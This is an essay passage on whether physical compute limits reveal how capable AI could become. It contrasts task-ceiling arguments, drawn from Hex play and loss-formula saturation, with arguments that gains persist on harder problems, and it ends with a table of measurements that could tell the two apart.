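People draw opposite conclusions from the same physical limits about how capable AI could become. On one view, we can learn almost nothing about this from the limits. On a 9×9 Hex board, play stops improving 10.5 orders of magnitude below the reference run, so the Sun's output is irrelevant. The loss formula also supports this view, since the next five orders of magnitude would remove more than 80% of the reducible loss. If most valuable tasks have similar ceilings, developers will run out of useful things to do with compute long before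 they run out of energy.

The other view is that people can always take on harder problems, just as players can move to a larger board. Science and engineering have no known equivalent of perfect play, and in a competition a small advantage can decide the result. Gundlach and colleagues accept that rivals with growing compute might keep pulling ahead in such contests, at least until they approach perfect play. In that case, the distance to the physical limits matters because it shows how long they could keep doing so.

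The first view is right about any single task with a fixed ceiling. Whether it is right about AI in general depends on how many important tasks have ceilings far above human ability, which physics can't settle. A distant limit rules out only one reason for progress to stop, a shortage of computation. Some measurements could help to separate the two views:

| Measurement | If gains are running out | If gains persist |
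|---|---|---|
| Models trained by one method at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, with data growing to match | Fewer index points for each order | About the same number for each order |
| Contests between two such models, one with ten times the compute | The larger model's advantage shrinks at higher levels | Its advantage stays the same |
| New tests well above the current record | Extra compute barely raises scores that are still low | Scores rise along the same S-shaped curve as on older tests |
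| Research problems that people haven't solved | Larger models solve few that smaller ones can't | Each order brings a similar share of the remaining problems within reach |

The first measurement would take about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in total, a little more than twice the reference run. Developers probably have some of the data already, because they usually test a method on small runs before a large one. They rarely publish this data for their best models.
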